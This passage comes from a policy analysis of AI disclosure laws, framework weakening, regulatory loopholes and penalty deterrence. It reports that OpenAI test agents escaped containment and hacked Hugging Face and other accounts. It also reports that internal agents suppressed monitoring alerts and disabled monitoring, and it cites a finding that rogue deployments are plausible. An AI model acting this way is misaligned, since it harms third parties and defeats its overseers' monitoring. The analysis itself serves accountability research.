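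Meta and OpenAI made different changes, and both disclosed them. For models that posed a high risk, Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" in its framework, and stated this plainly in its list of changes. The old text also told staff to reduce the risk to a moderate level, so the change may be smaller than it sounds. Since April 2025, OpenAI has allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection.

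None of these changes broke a law, because SB 53 lets developers withdraw such promises. Developers mostly disclosed that they had loosened their most important promises, but disclosure did not prevent the changes.

### The reward for promising less

If a law enforces only what a company promises, the company has a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer plans to run 20 safety tests a year and expects to finish two late. If it sets a deadline for every test in its framework, it risks two penalties of up to $1 million each under SB 53. If it commits only to testing "periodically", it risks no penalty for running the same tests on the same days.

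Besides the fines, a public finding that a developer broke its own safety rules could drive away customers and help people sue it, so lawyers who review a framework are likely to prefer loose wording. Numbers are especially risky because a regulator can easily check them.

Several developers, including Google DeepMind and xAI, have removed numbers from their thresholds. xAI's framework had required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. By June 2026, xAI had replaced this with a general promise to judge whether each risk was acceptable. The old limit was not very demanding, so dropping it may have done little harm in itself, but nobody could now use a test score to show that xAI had broken its promise.

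SB 53 lists the topics that developers must address, so they cannot leave out a difficult one. The institute's reviewers found that five companies, including Meta and xAI, had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, although these sometimes lacked measurable thresholds or independent audits. Meta alone added 57 commitments in 2026. The laws may therefore be making frameworks cover more subjects while individual promises become harder to enforce.

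In one case, a legal minimum did replace a stricter voluntary promise. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. It now promises to do so at least every twelve months, and said it made the change to "align with regulatory obligations". The EU's Code requires a review at least every twelve months. This change is minor, but developers could also reduce more important commitments to the legal minimum.

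### Did the laws cause the retreat?

Many of the changes came months before California passed SB 53, so their timing does not show that disclosure laws caused most of them. Anthropic weakened 47 commitments in October 2024, and OpenAI weakened 30 in April 2025. Across all twelve revisions, weakenings made up 78% of changes to existing commitments before SB 53 took effect and 72% afterwards. The share of silent changes under the strict standard rose from 60% to 67%. Zhu draws no causal conclusion from either comparison, because each rests on very few revisions.

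Developers that loosened their frameworks before the laws took effect may still have been responding to them. By 2024 the EU had passed the AI Act and California's legislature had approved SB 1047, so developers could already see that their voluntary promises might become binding. A company that expected this would have had a reason to loosen its framework before the law took effect.

Competition is at least as plausible an explanation. OpenAI's rule about adjusting its safeguards and Anthropic's new condition for delaying a model both refer directly to rivals. Promises have also become harder to keep. A promise to pause at a dangerous level of hacking ability is easy to keep while no model is close to that level, but by February 2026 OpenAI was treating its newest model as High in that ability.

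Some revisions may also be sensible corrections. Developers wrote their first frameworks before anyone had much experience testing for these dangers, and a badly chosen threshold can divert effort from more useful work. Zhu's method counts any loosened rule as a weakening, even if the old rule was not useful.

Researchers could test the effect of the laws more directly by comparing promises within the same framework. SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, so a framework's promise about bioweapons tests became enforceable in January 2026, while its promise about biased answers generally did not. If developers loosened the enforceable promises more than the others after that date, the law would be a likely cause. Competition could still distort the result if it made the catastrophic-risk promises harder to keep at the same time.

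## What did the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 show about disclosure?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California's SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to tell anyone. OpenAI announced its part in the break-in anyway and published a detailed report five weeks later. In November, California sued OpenAI, relying partly on what OpenAI had disclosed.

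### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

Most of the dates up to late August come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the findings, but the public cannot easily check what happened inside OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices early warning signs |
| From July 11 | The agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
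| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the break-in to its own tests |
| July 21 | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and announces its involvement |
| August 3 | Fifteen state attorneys general write to OpenAI, demanding that it preserve its records |
| August 20 | Alabama issues a subpoena |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and two outside groups publish theirs |
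| September | California opens a formal investigation and, on September 30, serves a subpoena |
| November 16 | California sues |

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and said it was sharing them to help defenders understand what had happened and what models could now do. A week later, it added that the agents had also got into four accounts on other services, and that agents in other tests had entered a few more accounts. It said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in.

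OpenAI's August account was less flattering than its July one. In July, OpenAI wrote that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity, but the August timeline shows that this happened on July 19, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI also admitted that one of its teams had seen warning signs in late May, and that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July had not understood their significance. The company monitored many of its other training runs for this kind of misbehaviour, but not these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. These admissions are equally useful to other developers and to anyone who wants to sue OpenAI.

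OpenAI also engaged METR and Redwood Research to investigate how the models had behaved, and they published their report separately. Because their investigation was about the models, OpenAI remains the main public source on why the May warning went no further.

Anthropic and Meta reported break-outs of their own within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The announcement may have led both companies to search their own records. It may also have made silence look worse, as the theory of unravelling predicts.

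### Did SB 53 require OpenAI to report it?

SB 53's definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them do not seem to fit the Hugging Face incident. Two require a death or an injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt. The third requires catastrophic harm.

The fourth kind is a model's use of deception against its developer's controls or monitoring. It requires a materially increased catastrophic risk, but no injury. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception may not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control, which would support an argument that the risk had increased.

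Deception is harder to establish. A model can get past a control by exploiting a flaw in it without deceiving anybody, and it is unclear whether this counts as deception. According to Constantin, Politico reported that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. Governor Newsom seems to have taken a similar view. In September he asked state agencies how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

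There is a stronger case that SB 53 covered something OpenAI disclosed in October. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the company had found that agents in internal use could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This is close to the wording of the fourth kind of incident, though the state would still have to show deception and a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI may have reported it to the state, but the public would not know because these reports are confidential.

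SB 53 therefore probably did not require OpenAI to make the July announcement, but OpenAI was under practical pressure to make it. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and reported it to the FBI, so investigators might have traced it to OpenAI anyway. OpenAI's later disclosures are somewhat better evidence of voluntary openness. In late September, for example, it revealed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports. By then, however, several states were investigating and outside researchers were finding incidents themselves.

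The public might have learned less about the incident if SB 53 had applied. The law would have given OpenAI 15 days, until August 4, to send the state a short confidential report. OpenAI instead disclosed the incident publicly two weeks before that date and later published far more than the law requires.

OpenAI once opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. This requirement would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but probably not agents that disable OpenAI's own monitoring.

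The recommendations that Newsom released on November 18 would make more incidents reportable and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. OpenAI made its July announcement within 48 hours of connecting the break-in to its tests, so a shorter deadline would have made little difference in this case. A wider definition of a reportable incident would matter more, because it would cover incidents that a company has not chosen to announce.

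### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit makes two claims against OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance, which in law means conduct that harms or endangers a whole community.

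Neither is a claim under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice, so the state could still use SB 53 in the case. But the allegations reported so far concern misleading statements, poor safeguards and unauthorised access to other people's systems. A general consumer law also lets Bonta challenge a much wider range of assurances than SB 53's ban on misleading statements does.

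The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court found 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The court could count many more violations, for instance one for each misleading statement. Bonta is also asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost it far more.

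Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The company told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than it had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Bonta also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

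The figure of 80 is hard to interpret because an agent that opens a website it should not have reached and an agent that breaks into a hospital could each count as one loss of control. Bonta's office has called these events "cyber incidents", but IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported them itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about them.

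Bonta also complains that OpenAI responded to his subpoenas with little beyond material that was already public, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders (complaint quoted in The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026).

*California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times. The company cites its technical report, the independent report and its notices to affected organisations. It also says the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major laboratory has found. It says no other incident was as severe as the Hugging Face one, while the state cites an agent that hacked into an Australian government health statistics site in June. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

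Both sides may be partly right about OpenAI's openness, because a company can share information freely in public reports and still be guarded when answering a subpoena. In its reports, OpenAI decided which incidents to explain and how to explain them. In response to the subpoena, it had to answer questions someone else had chosen, knowing that the answers could become evidence. Bonta also sued less than seven weeks after serving the September subpoena, which is not long for a company to produce a large set of documents.

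The case could produce a fuller account than any disclosure so far. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, might show exactly what happened. Much of that material may stay private if the two sides settle before trial.

### The European inquiries

European regulators have moved more slowly. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal prototype, which helps that argument, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, also took part.

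It is also unclear whether European law required OpenAI to report the incident. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* puts the start of the relevant reporting duties in August 2027. But OpenAI had signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The Commission could not yet impose fines in July, so OpenAI risked no immediate penalty by staying silent.

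### What other developers may learn from it

OpenAI's disclosures made it possible to hold the company to account. According to NPR, California's complaint draws on them, and Alabama cited OpenAI's July post in its subpoena. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* notes that Newsom's order proposed making incidents like the Hugging Face attack reportable. Without the July announcement, officials might have known only that someone's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

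Other developers may conclude that they should disclose less. OpenAI's admission that it missed warning signs in May supports Bonta's claim that the attack was foreseeable, and OpenAI also supplied his figure of 80. A developer that monitored its agents less closely would have had fewer incidents to report.

Alabama's subpoena could also discourage staff from raising concerns. It asked OpenAI to identify everyone who had ever raised a safety concern about any model test. The state may be looking for witnesses, and the subpoena grew out of the 15-state letter, which had asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers. But an engineer might hesitate to write down a worry if doing so could put her name on a list for state investigators. Aviation's reporting scheme avoids this problem by removing names.

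But disclosure alone probably did not cause the California lawsuit. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-outs, and Bonta's suit names neither. OpenAI's incident may have been worse, or its earlier assurances more misleading. Bonta blames OpenAI for saying too little, arguing that its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations" have hidden the true extent of the problem. A careful lawyer could read the case as a warning against partial disclosure and advise a client to disclose either everything or nothing. The better advice depends largely on how likely outsiders are to discover what the client leaves out.

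So far OpenAI has continued to disclose incidents. It made damaging admissions in its August report, published three weeks after the 15-state letter, and made further disclosures about government websites and disabled monitoring in September and October. But all of these came before California sued, and the company may have expected investigators to find the incidents anyway.

One way to test whether the lawsuit has made developers more secretive is to take the incidents that victims or outside researchers discover independently and count how many the developer had already announced. This is a better measure than the total number of announcements, because OpenAI now monitors its agents more closely and may report more incidents even if it has become less willing to disclose them. Suppose outsiders found 20 incidents in the year before the lawsuit and developers had already announced 10 of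 them. If that fell to 4 out of 20 the following year, developers would probably have become more reluctant to disclose. With so few incidents, a smaller change could easily be chance.

Future reports could also show whether the lawsuit has made developers less candid. If they still admit when they first saw a warning and why they failed to act, the lawsuit has probably not frightened them much. Reports that describe only the models' behaviour and the repairs would suggest that lawyers had started to remove the admissions most useful in court. If internal messages came out in discovery, they might show more directly why OpenAI decided to speak in July and whether anyone at the company argued against it.

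Researchers may have little time to make the comparison. If California widens its reporting duty in 2027, developers will have to report many incidents whose disclosure is now voluntary. An increase in reports would then be weak evidence that developers had become more willing to disclose.

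## Do disclosure rules push work to where they do not apply?

Disclosure rules have led firms in other industries to move where the rules do not apply, most clearly in American financial markets. In AI, the best-documented shift of this kind is using powerful models internally before release, or without releasing them at all. Developers had good commercial reasons to do this before any disclosure law existed. They could also keep a model just under a legal threshold, move work abroad or transfer it to another owner. The reasons to expect those moves come mainly from the wording of the laws and what firms in other industries did.

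### Keeping the model inside the company

A disclosure duty that begins at release rewards a developer for delaying release. California's SB 53 required no transparency report for the internal prototype that was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had not made it available to customers. Legislators chose this boundary. A California Legislature bill analysis lists an amendment that removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements and made summaries of them confidential.

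Internal models can be riskier than released ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that companies often use internal "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. A company may also let an internal model change the company's code or start training runs, which it would never let a customer's chatbot do. Kwon and Casper find three gaps in how the EU, California and New York rules, and a 2025 Senate bill, deal with internal models.

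The first gap is unclear scope. California and New York require developers to explain in their frameworks how they review risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". Suppose 40 engineers spend a month using a new model to write training code. The company could call this testing, because the engineers are also looking for faults, or extensive use, because they rely on the results, and its choice could determine whether the review is due.

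The EU's AI Act has a wider scope, but it is untested. It covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and exempts those built solely for scientific research. Its rules for general-purpose models refer only to placing a model on the market. But under one of the Act's explanatory passages, a model counts as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper argue that this would cover most models that companies actually use internally, since companies usually connect them to tools and infrastructure. They also argue that speeding up commercial AI development should not count as scientific research.

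The second gap is that companies assess a model at one moment, but an internal model can change every day. Customers want a stable product, so a released model comes in distinct versions. Staff can keep training an internal model on their own code, give it new tools or split it into several variants. California and New York let each developer decide which changes are large enough to require new disclosures. The EU's Code of Practice requires an updated report when changes materially undermine the developer's earlier safety case, but the developer makes that judgment too.

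Small changes can add up without triggering a new assessment. Suppose a company promises a new assessment whenever a change raises a model's hacking score by at least 10 points, and then makes five changes that each add 4 points. The score rises by 20 points, but no single change reaches 10. If the company had to measure from the last version it assessed, the third change would trigger a new assessment. Regulators could require this without deciding which tests the company uses.

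The third gap is that regulators cannot know which internal models exist unless someone inside the company tells them. The Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code, training data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. New York's registration system will identify the large developers but not their internal models. In the EU, the detailed Model Report is due when a model goes on the market, so for a purely internal model the AI Office mainly receives the company's general framework.

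According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's six weeks of internal use of Claude Mythos Preview fit this pattern.

But neither source shows that companies do this to avoid disclosure. Companies need time to test a model, and a strong coding model can help them build the next one before their rivals do. Longer delays since January 2026 would be hard to interpret, because models also became much better at hacking that year, which is a good reason to test them longer.

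A developer that never releases a model, to avoid publishing a transparency report, gives up the revenue from selling it. The report costs very little by comparison, so the duty to publish one probably wouldn't keep a profitable model off the market for long. It is more likely to affect close decisions, such as whether to sell the strongest model or a weaker version of it.

Some developers have also been more open about internal models than the law requires. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit access to their most capable internal models. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR says it concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. However, participation was voluntary, so a developer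 with more to hide could have declined.

### What developers could report about internal models

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of disclosures that would make the required reports on internal use more informative. They group them under four headings:

| Heading | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones and where they are stronger; scores on a few tests of AI research skill; the share of computing power for running models that goes to internal ones |
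| Usage | The kinds of task; how long models work without human direction; how much of the change to the training process a human expert reviews, and how |
| Mitigations | Monitoring and other safeguards; how the company tried to defeat them; results of tests for misaligned behaviour |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond; how it updates its rules |

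If companies will not report everything, Charnock and colleagues would have them report first on safeguards, worrying behaviours and planned responses, differences between internal and public models, and human review of changes to training. They suggest a new report after any significant change in internal use, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. Most of the cost would come at the start, when a company has to draw up an inventory of its internal models.

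Their definition of an internal model may be more useful than the list. It covers any model that does sensitive work, such as conducting AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can also buy that model. The duty would depend on what the model does, so a developer could not avoid it by delaying a release.

The company would still be describing its own work, and outsiders could not easily check its account. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks, but they think the incentive to mislead is weak because regulators could later use the written record against it. That seems optimistic for a model that nobody outside the company can test.

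Kwon and Casper suggest a trigger that is easier to verify: the total computing power a company has used to run a model. A company could not avoid it by calling the work research. But a harmless model that summarises every employee's email might reach the limit before a dangerous one that staff use occasionally. A law could use both triggers, and the computing limit would cover heavily used models that a company had classed as unimportant. Either trigger could burden ordinary research if legislators set it too low.

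### Staying below the threshold

California and New York both count later training toward their threshold of 10^26 operations, so a developer cannot avoid it by splitting training into stages. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8×10^25 operations, 20% below the threshold, then uses another 3×10^25 on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. The total is 1.1×10^26, so the model is covered.

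The result is less certain if two companies divide the work. Suppose one company does the first 8×10^25 operations and sells the model to another, which adds 3×10^25. The finished model is above the limit of 10^26, but neither company used that many operations itself, and both laws define a frontier developer partly by how much computing power "the person has used" or intends to use. A court might still attribute the whole amount to the second company. If the two planned the split together, New York could also argue that they count as one person, because its law defines a person to include a group "acting in concert". The definitions in AGORA's copy of SB 53 include no similar provision.

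A more practical way to stay below the threshold is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger model's outputs. The small model can learn some of the larger one's abilities with much less computing power. New York's original RAISE Act applied to models distilled from a frontier model if the computing power cost more than $5 million, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The amendments removed that clause, and neither the final text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), nor SB 53 has a similar one.

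| Model in the example | Operations used to train it | Frontier model in California and New York? |
|---|---|---|
| Large model after its first training run | 8×10^25 | No |
| The same model after later training | 1.1×10^26 | Yes |
| Small model trained on the large one's outputs | 2×10^25 | Probably not |

A state could argue that the small model is a modified version of the large one, but this argument is harder to make in New York, which deleted the clause. The EU's safety duties start at 10^25 operations, so they would still apply if the developer offered the small model in Europe.

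A developer could distill a large model into a small one, keep the large model for its own staff, and sell only the small one. A large frontier developer would still have to publish a framework and send the state confidential summaries about the large model. But neither model would need a transparency report, even though customers would be using a model distilled from a frontier model.

Developers also have ordinary reasons to make small models, which are cheaper and faster to run. A leading company has little reason to stay below the threshold if that means a weaker flagship model. Staying below is more tempting for a company that would only just cross the threshold.

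If developers deliberately keep models below the threshold, researchers should find an unusual number just under it. For example, eight models between 9×10^25 and 10^26 operations and none between 10^26 and 1.1×10^26 would suggest avoidance. But the state laws do not require developers to publish their computing totals, so researchers would struggle to run this test. With so few developers, even a real pattern could be hard to distinguish from chance.

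New York could restore its distillation clause, perhaps with the same cost limit so that it does not cover every small model trained on a chatbot's answers. Another option is to require a short report on the large model whenever a developer sells a model distilled from it. SB 53 already requires a yearly review of its definitions, starting by January 2027. Reviewers must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered and whether a company can tell before training that its model will be covered.

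### Moving work across borders

Developers can more easily avoid a disclosure law that applies where they train models than one that applies where they sell them. Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a year in Europe and expects a disclosure duty to cost it $20 million. If the duty applied only to training done in Europe, the developer could train elsewhere, perhaps for an extra $5 million, and keep its European customers. If the duty applied to every model sold in Europe, the developer would have to give up the $2 billion to avoid it.

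The EU's rules mostly follow the second approach. New York's Act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so a developer that moves its training to Texas is still covered if it offers the model to New Yorkers. California's SB 53 has no explicit geographical limit, but Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state. A developer might therefore argue that SB 53 does not cover a model it trains and uses entirely outside California.

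Market-based laws may not cover a model that the developer never offers for sale. An American company could sell one model in Europe while using a stronger one only in the United States. The Hugging Face incident has raised this problem in practice. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a European Commission official said the AI Act's rules would not apply during testing, but would if a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market.

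On that reading, the Commission could act after an escape but could not demand much information about the testing beforehand. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* describes a somewhat broader theory, from unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission acts on that theory and wins, developers will have less reason to keep risky work outside Europe.

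Access to the European market already seems to give the Commission some influence. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials said Anthropic and OpenAI had told the Commission about their testing incidents before announcing them. They did so shortly before the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The companies may have been trying to build goodwill with their new regulator, so the briefings don't show that they thought they were legally required to disclose the incidents.

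In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that European authorities still had no direct access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, although Britain's AI Security Institute had tested it. This is weak evidence that Anthropic was avoiding EU rules, because the company had restricted the model everywhere, citing its hacking ability. OpenAI, meanwhile, had offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model of its own.

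A model that a company released everywhere except the EU would be better evidence, especially if internal documents gave disclosure as the reason. Even then, European privacy or copyright law might explain the decision. A company's decision to move training to another country would be even harder to interpret, because developers also choose data centre sites for access to electricity and chips.

*Why Do Foreign Firms Leave U.S. Equity Markets?* examines foreign companies that ended their registration with the SEC between 2002 and 2008. Leaving was extremely difficult until the SEC relaxed its rules in 2007. Departures then rose sharply, so many of the companies may have wanted to leave earlier. Before leaving, they had grown more slowly, needed less capital and had poorer share returns than the foreign companies that stayed, so they had less need for the American market. By the same reasoning,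 an AI developer with few European customers is more likely to withdraw from Europe than one that earns a fifth of its revenue there.

### Leaving the regulated group or selling to another owner

The best evidence that a disclosure law can cause firms to move out of its reach comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required public companies to do much more to check their financial controls. Some companies responded by "going dark", meaning they stopped filing reports with the SEC while investors could still trade their shares in less regulated markets.

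A company could usually go dark if it had fewer than 300 shareholders on its official list. Many investors hold shares through a bank or broker, which counts as a single shareholder, so a company with thousands of real owners could qualify. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does Sarbanes-Oxley Hurt Shareholders and Hide Poor Management?* reports that 198 companies went dark in 2003, up from 67 the year before.

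Leuz, Triantis and Wang (2008), in *Why Do Firms Go Dark?*, studied about 480 companies that went dark between 1998 and 2004, meaning they stopped reporting to the SEC while their shares continued to trade. After allowing for share prices, the number of new listings and the long-term trend, they estimated that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act led about 10 more companies a month to go dark. The number also rose when the SEC proposed rules for the Act's expensive checks on financial controls, and fell after it gave companies more time to comply. This timing makes it less likely that some other event caused the increase.

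Companies had mixed motives for going dark. Those that left were smaller, more indebted and closer to bankruptcy than those that could have left but stayed, so many probably left to save money. *Why Do Firms Go Dark?* (Marosi and Massoud, 2007) also found that compliance costs were important. But Leuz and his co-authors found signs of concealment too. Companies were more likely to leave if they had spare cash that managers could misuse or few independent directors. After the Act, spare cash became a stronger predictor of leaving and financial distress a weaker one. Few companies that left kept publishing even information that cost little to publish, such as financial updates on their websites.

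Share prices fell by about 10% on average when companies announced they were going dark. The theory of unravelling predicts a similar sceptical reaction to silence, though investors may also have inferred that the companies' prospects had worsened.

Leading AI developers cannot escape disclosure laws so easily. The American AI laws apply above thresholds of computing power and revenue, and a company cannot reduce either without hurting its business. The companies that went dark were mostly small and had little need for outside investors, so the closest equivalent would be an AI company near a threshold. Some states separately required companies to give shareholders financial statements, and companies incorporated there were less likely to go dark. Overlapping AI laws might have the same effect, since a developer that escaped one state's law would still have to comply with the others.

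A firm can also stay in the regulated group but sell the assets that attract attention. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025) found in *Sustainability or Greenwashing* that companies under environmental pressure sold polluting plants to buyers facing less pressure, and that pollution did not fall afterwards. The working-paper version covers 888 sales between 2000 and 2020. After a publicised environmental incident, a company was 1.3 percentage points more likely to sell a polluting plant, almost double the usual rate. Sales of plants that released no toxic chemicals did not rise in this way.

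The buyers were more often private companies without environmental ratings. Many were already the sellers' suppliers, customers or partners, so a seller could keep using a plant's output without owning it. Sellers then talked more about their environmental policies on investor calls, their ratings improved, and regulators took action against them less often.

Companies made these sales in response to bad publicity, though, not a new disclosure law. The pollution figures come from the Toxics Release Inventory, which relies largely on companies' own estimates. A sold plant still has to report to the inventory, so the sales moved plants away from public pressure without ending the duty to disclose. After the Dodd-Frank Act, by contrast, public companies did not sell off more of their most dangerous mines. Disclosure may lead companies to shift work in this way, but it does not always do so.

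An AI developer could similarly transfer a model to a partner and buy back the results. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that, under New York's law, companies that only license, host or use someone else's model are not frontier developers. A partner that used the model for risky research without training it further might therefore have no duty to report on that work. The law would still cover the original developer, but that developer might know little about the partner's work.

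Selling or licensing a model would normally count as deploying it, so the developer would first have to publish a transparency report. But sharing a model mainly for development does not count, so a developer could give a contractor an unreleased model to improve without publishing anything. Companies have legitimate reasons to use contractors this way, including cost and specialist skill.

New York partly addresses this by requiring large developers to renew their registration whenever a frontier model changes owners. The regulator should therefore learn of a sale, but it might not learn of a licence that leaves ownership unchanged. Duchin and his co-authors suggest that regulators and rating agencies count pollution from a company's suppliers and partners as well as its own. For AI, rules could require the seller to pass its safety information to the buyer, and require any company that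 runs a transferred frontier model for sensitive work to take over the reporting duties. The second requirement would need an exception for ordinary users of openly released models, or it could cover thousands of small firms that have no practical way to assess catastrophic risk.

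## Can concealment be detected and deterred?

Fines alone probably won't deter a large AI developer from concealing something valuable, at least in the United States. California's maximum penalty is small, and outsiders have little chance of discovering facts that only the company holds. Employees and outside evaluators can make discovery more likely, but American law gives them limited protection. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 may have made others more cautious.

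### When concealment pays

A company that cares only about money will conceal something if it expects to gain more than it expects to lose. Concealment does not pay if

*p* × *F* > *g*

where *p* is the chance that the state detects and proves the violation, *F* is the penalty and *g* is what the company gains by concealing. The economist Gary Becker made this way of thinking about punishment standard in 1968.

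Detecting concealment and proving it are separate steps. If someone discovers one hidden result in five and the state can prove half of those cases, *p* is one in ten. Proof may be difficult under California's SB 53, because a misleading statement is lawful if the company made it reasonably and in good faith.

California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest large developer, which earns just over $500 million. If the chance of detection and proof is one in ten, the expected penalty is $100,000 per violation. Suppose an honest report would delay a profitable model by a month and cost the developer $50 million. Concealment would remain profitable unless the developer risked penalties for at least 500 separate violations. Better detection alone could not close this gap, because the penalty would be at most $1 million per violation even if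 detection were certain.

The table assumes the same one-in-ten chance and gives amounts in dollars for the states and euros for the EU.

| Law | Maximum, revenue of 500 million | Expected penalty | Maximum, revenue of 20 billion | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 million | 100,000 | 1 million | 100,000 |
| New York, first violation | 1 million | 100,000 | 1 million | 100,000 |
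| New York, later violations | 3 million | 300,000 | 3 million | 300,000 |
| European Union | 15 million | 1.5 million | 600 million | 60 million |

Only the EU's maximum increases with the company's size, and it would outweigh a gain of 50 million only for the larger developer. California and New York both considered higher penalties. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists a cut from $10 million to $1 million among the bill's late changes. New York's amendments reduced its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even the original amounts would not have deterred a single violation worth $50 million to the developer at these odds.

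A company caught concealing a danger could lose much more than the fine. If a developer worth $300 billion lost 1% of its value, its owners would lose $3 billion, and a one-in-ten chance of that is an expected loss of $300 million. Companies that stopped filing public financial reports after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act lost about 10% of their value. But investors may care less about a hidden biological-weapons test than about hidden debts, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

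Private lawsuits add little until someone is hurt. Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalties, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that New York's law gives individuals no right to sue either. Injured people can still bring ordinary negligence claims, and a concealed test result would help their case. States can also use broader laws, as California did when it sued OpenAI in November.

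SB 53's penalties fall on the company, so a manager who hides a bad result could earn a bonus while shareholders pay the fine. Personal liability would penalize the manager directly. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, a chief executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. The proposed FRONTIER Act includes civil or criminal penalties for non-compliance, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). However, the threat of prison for knowingly hiding bad results may lead executives to avoid learning about them.

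### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The Volkswagen emissions case shows that a large penalty may not deter a firm that expects to escape detection. American law allowed fines of up to $37,500 for each car that broke the emissions rules, or about $18 billion for the roughly 480,000 cars first at issue. A manager who put the chance of detection at 1% would have calculated an expected fine of about $180 million.

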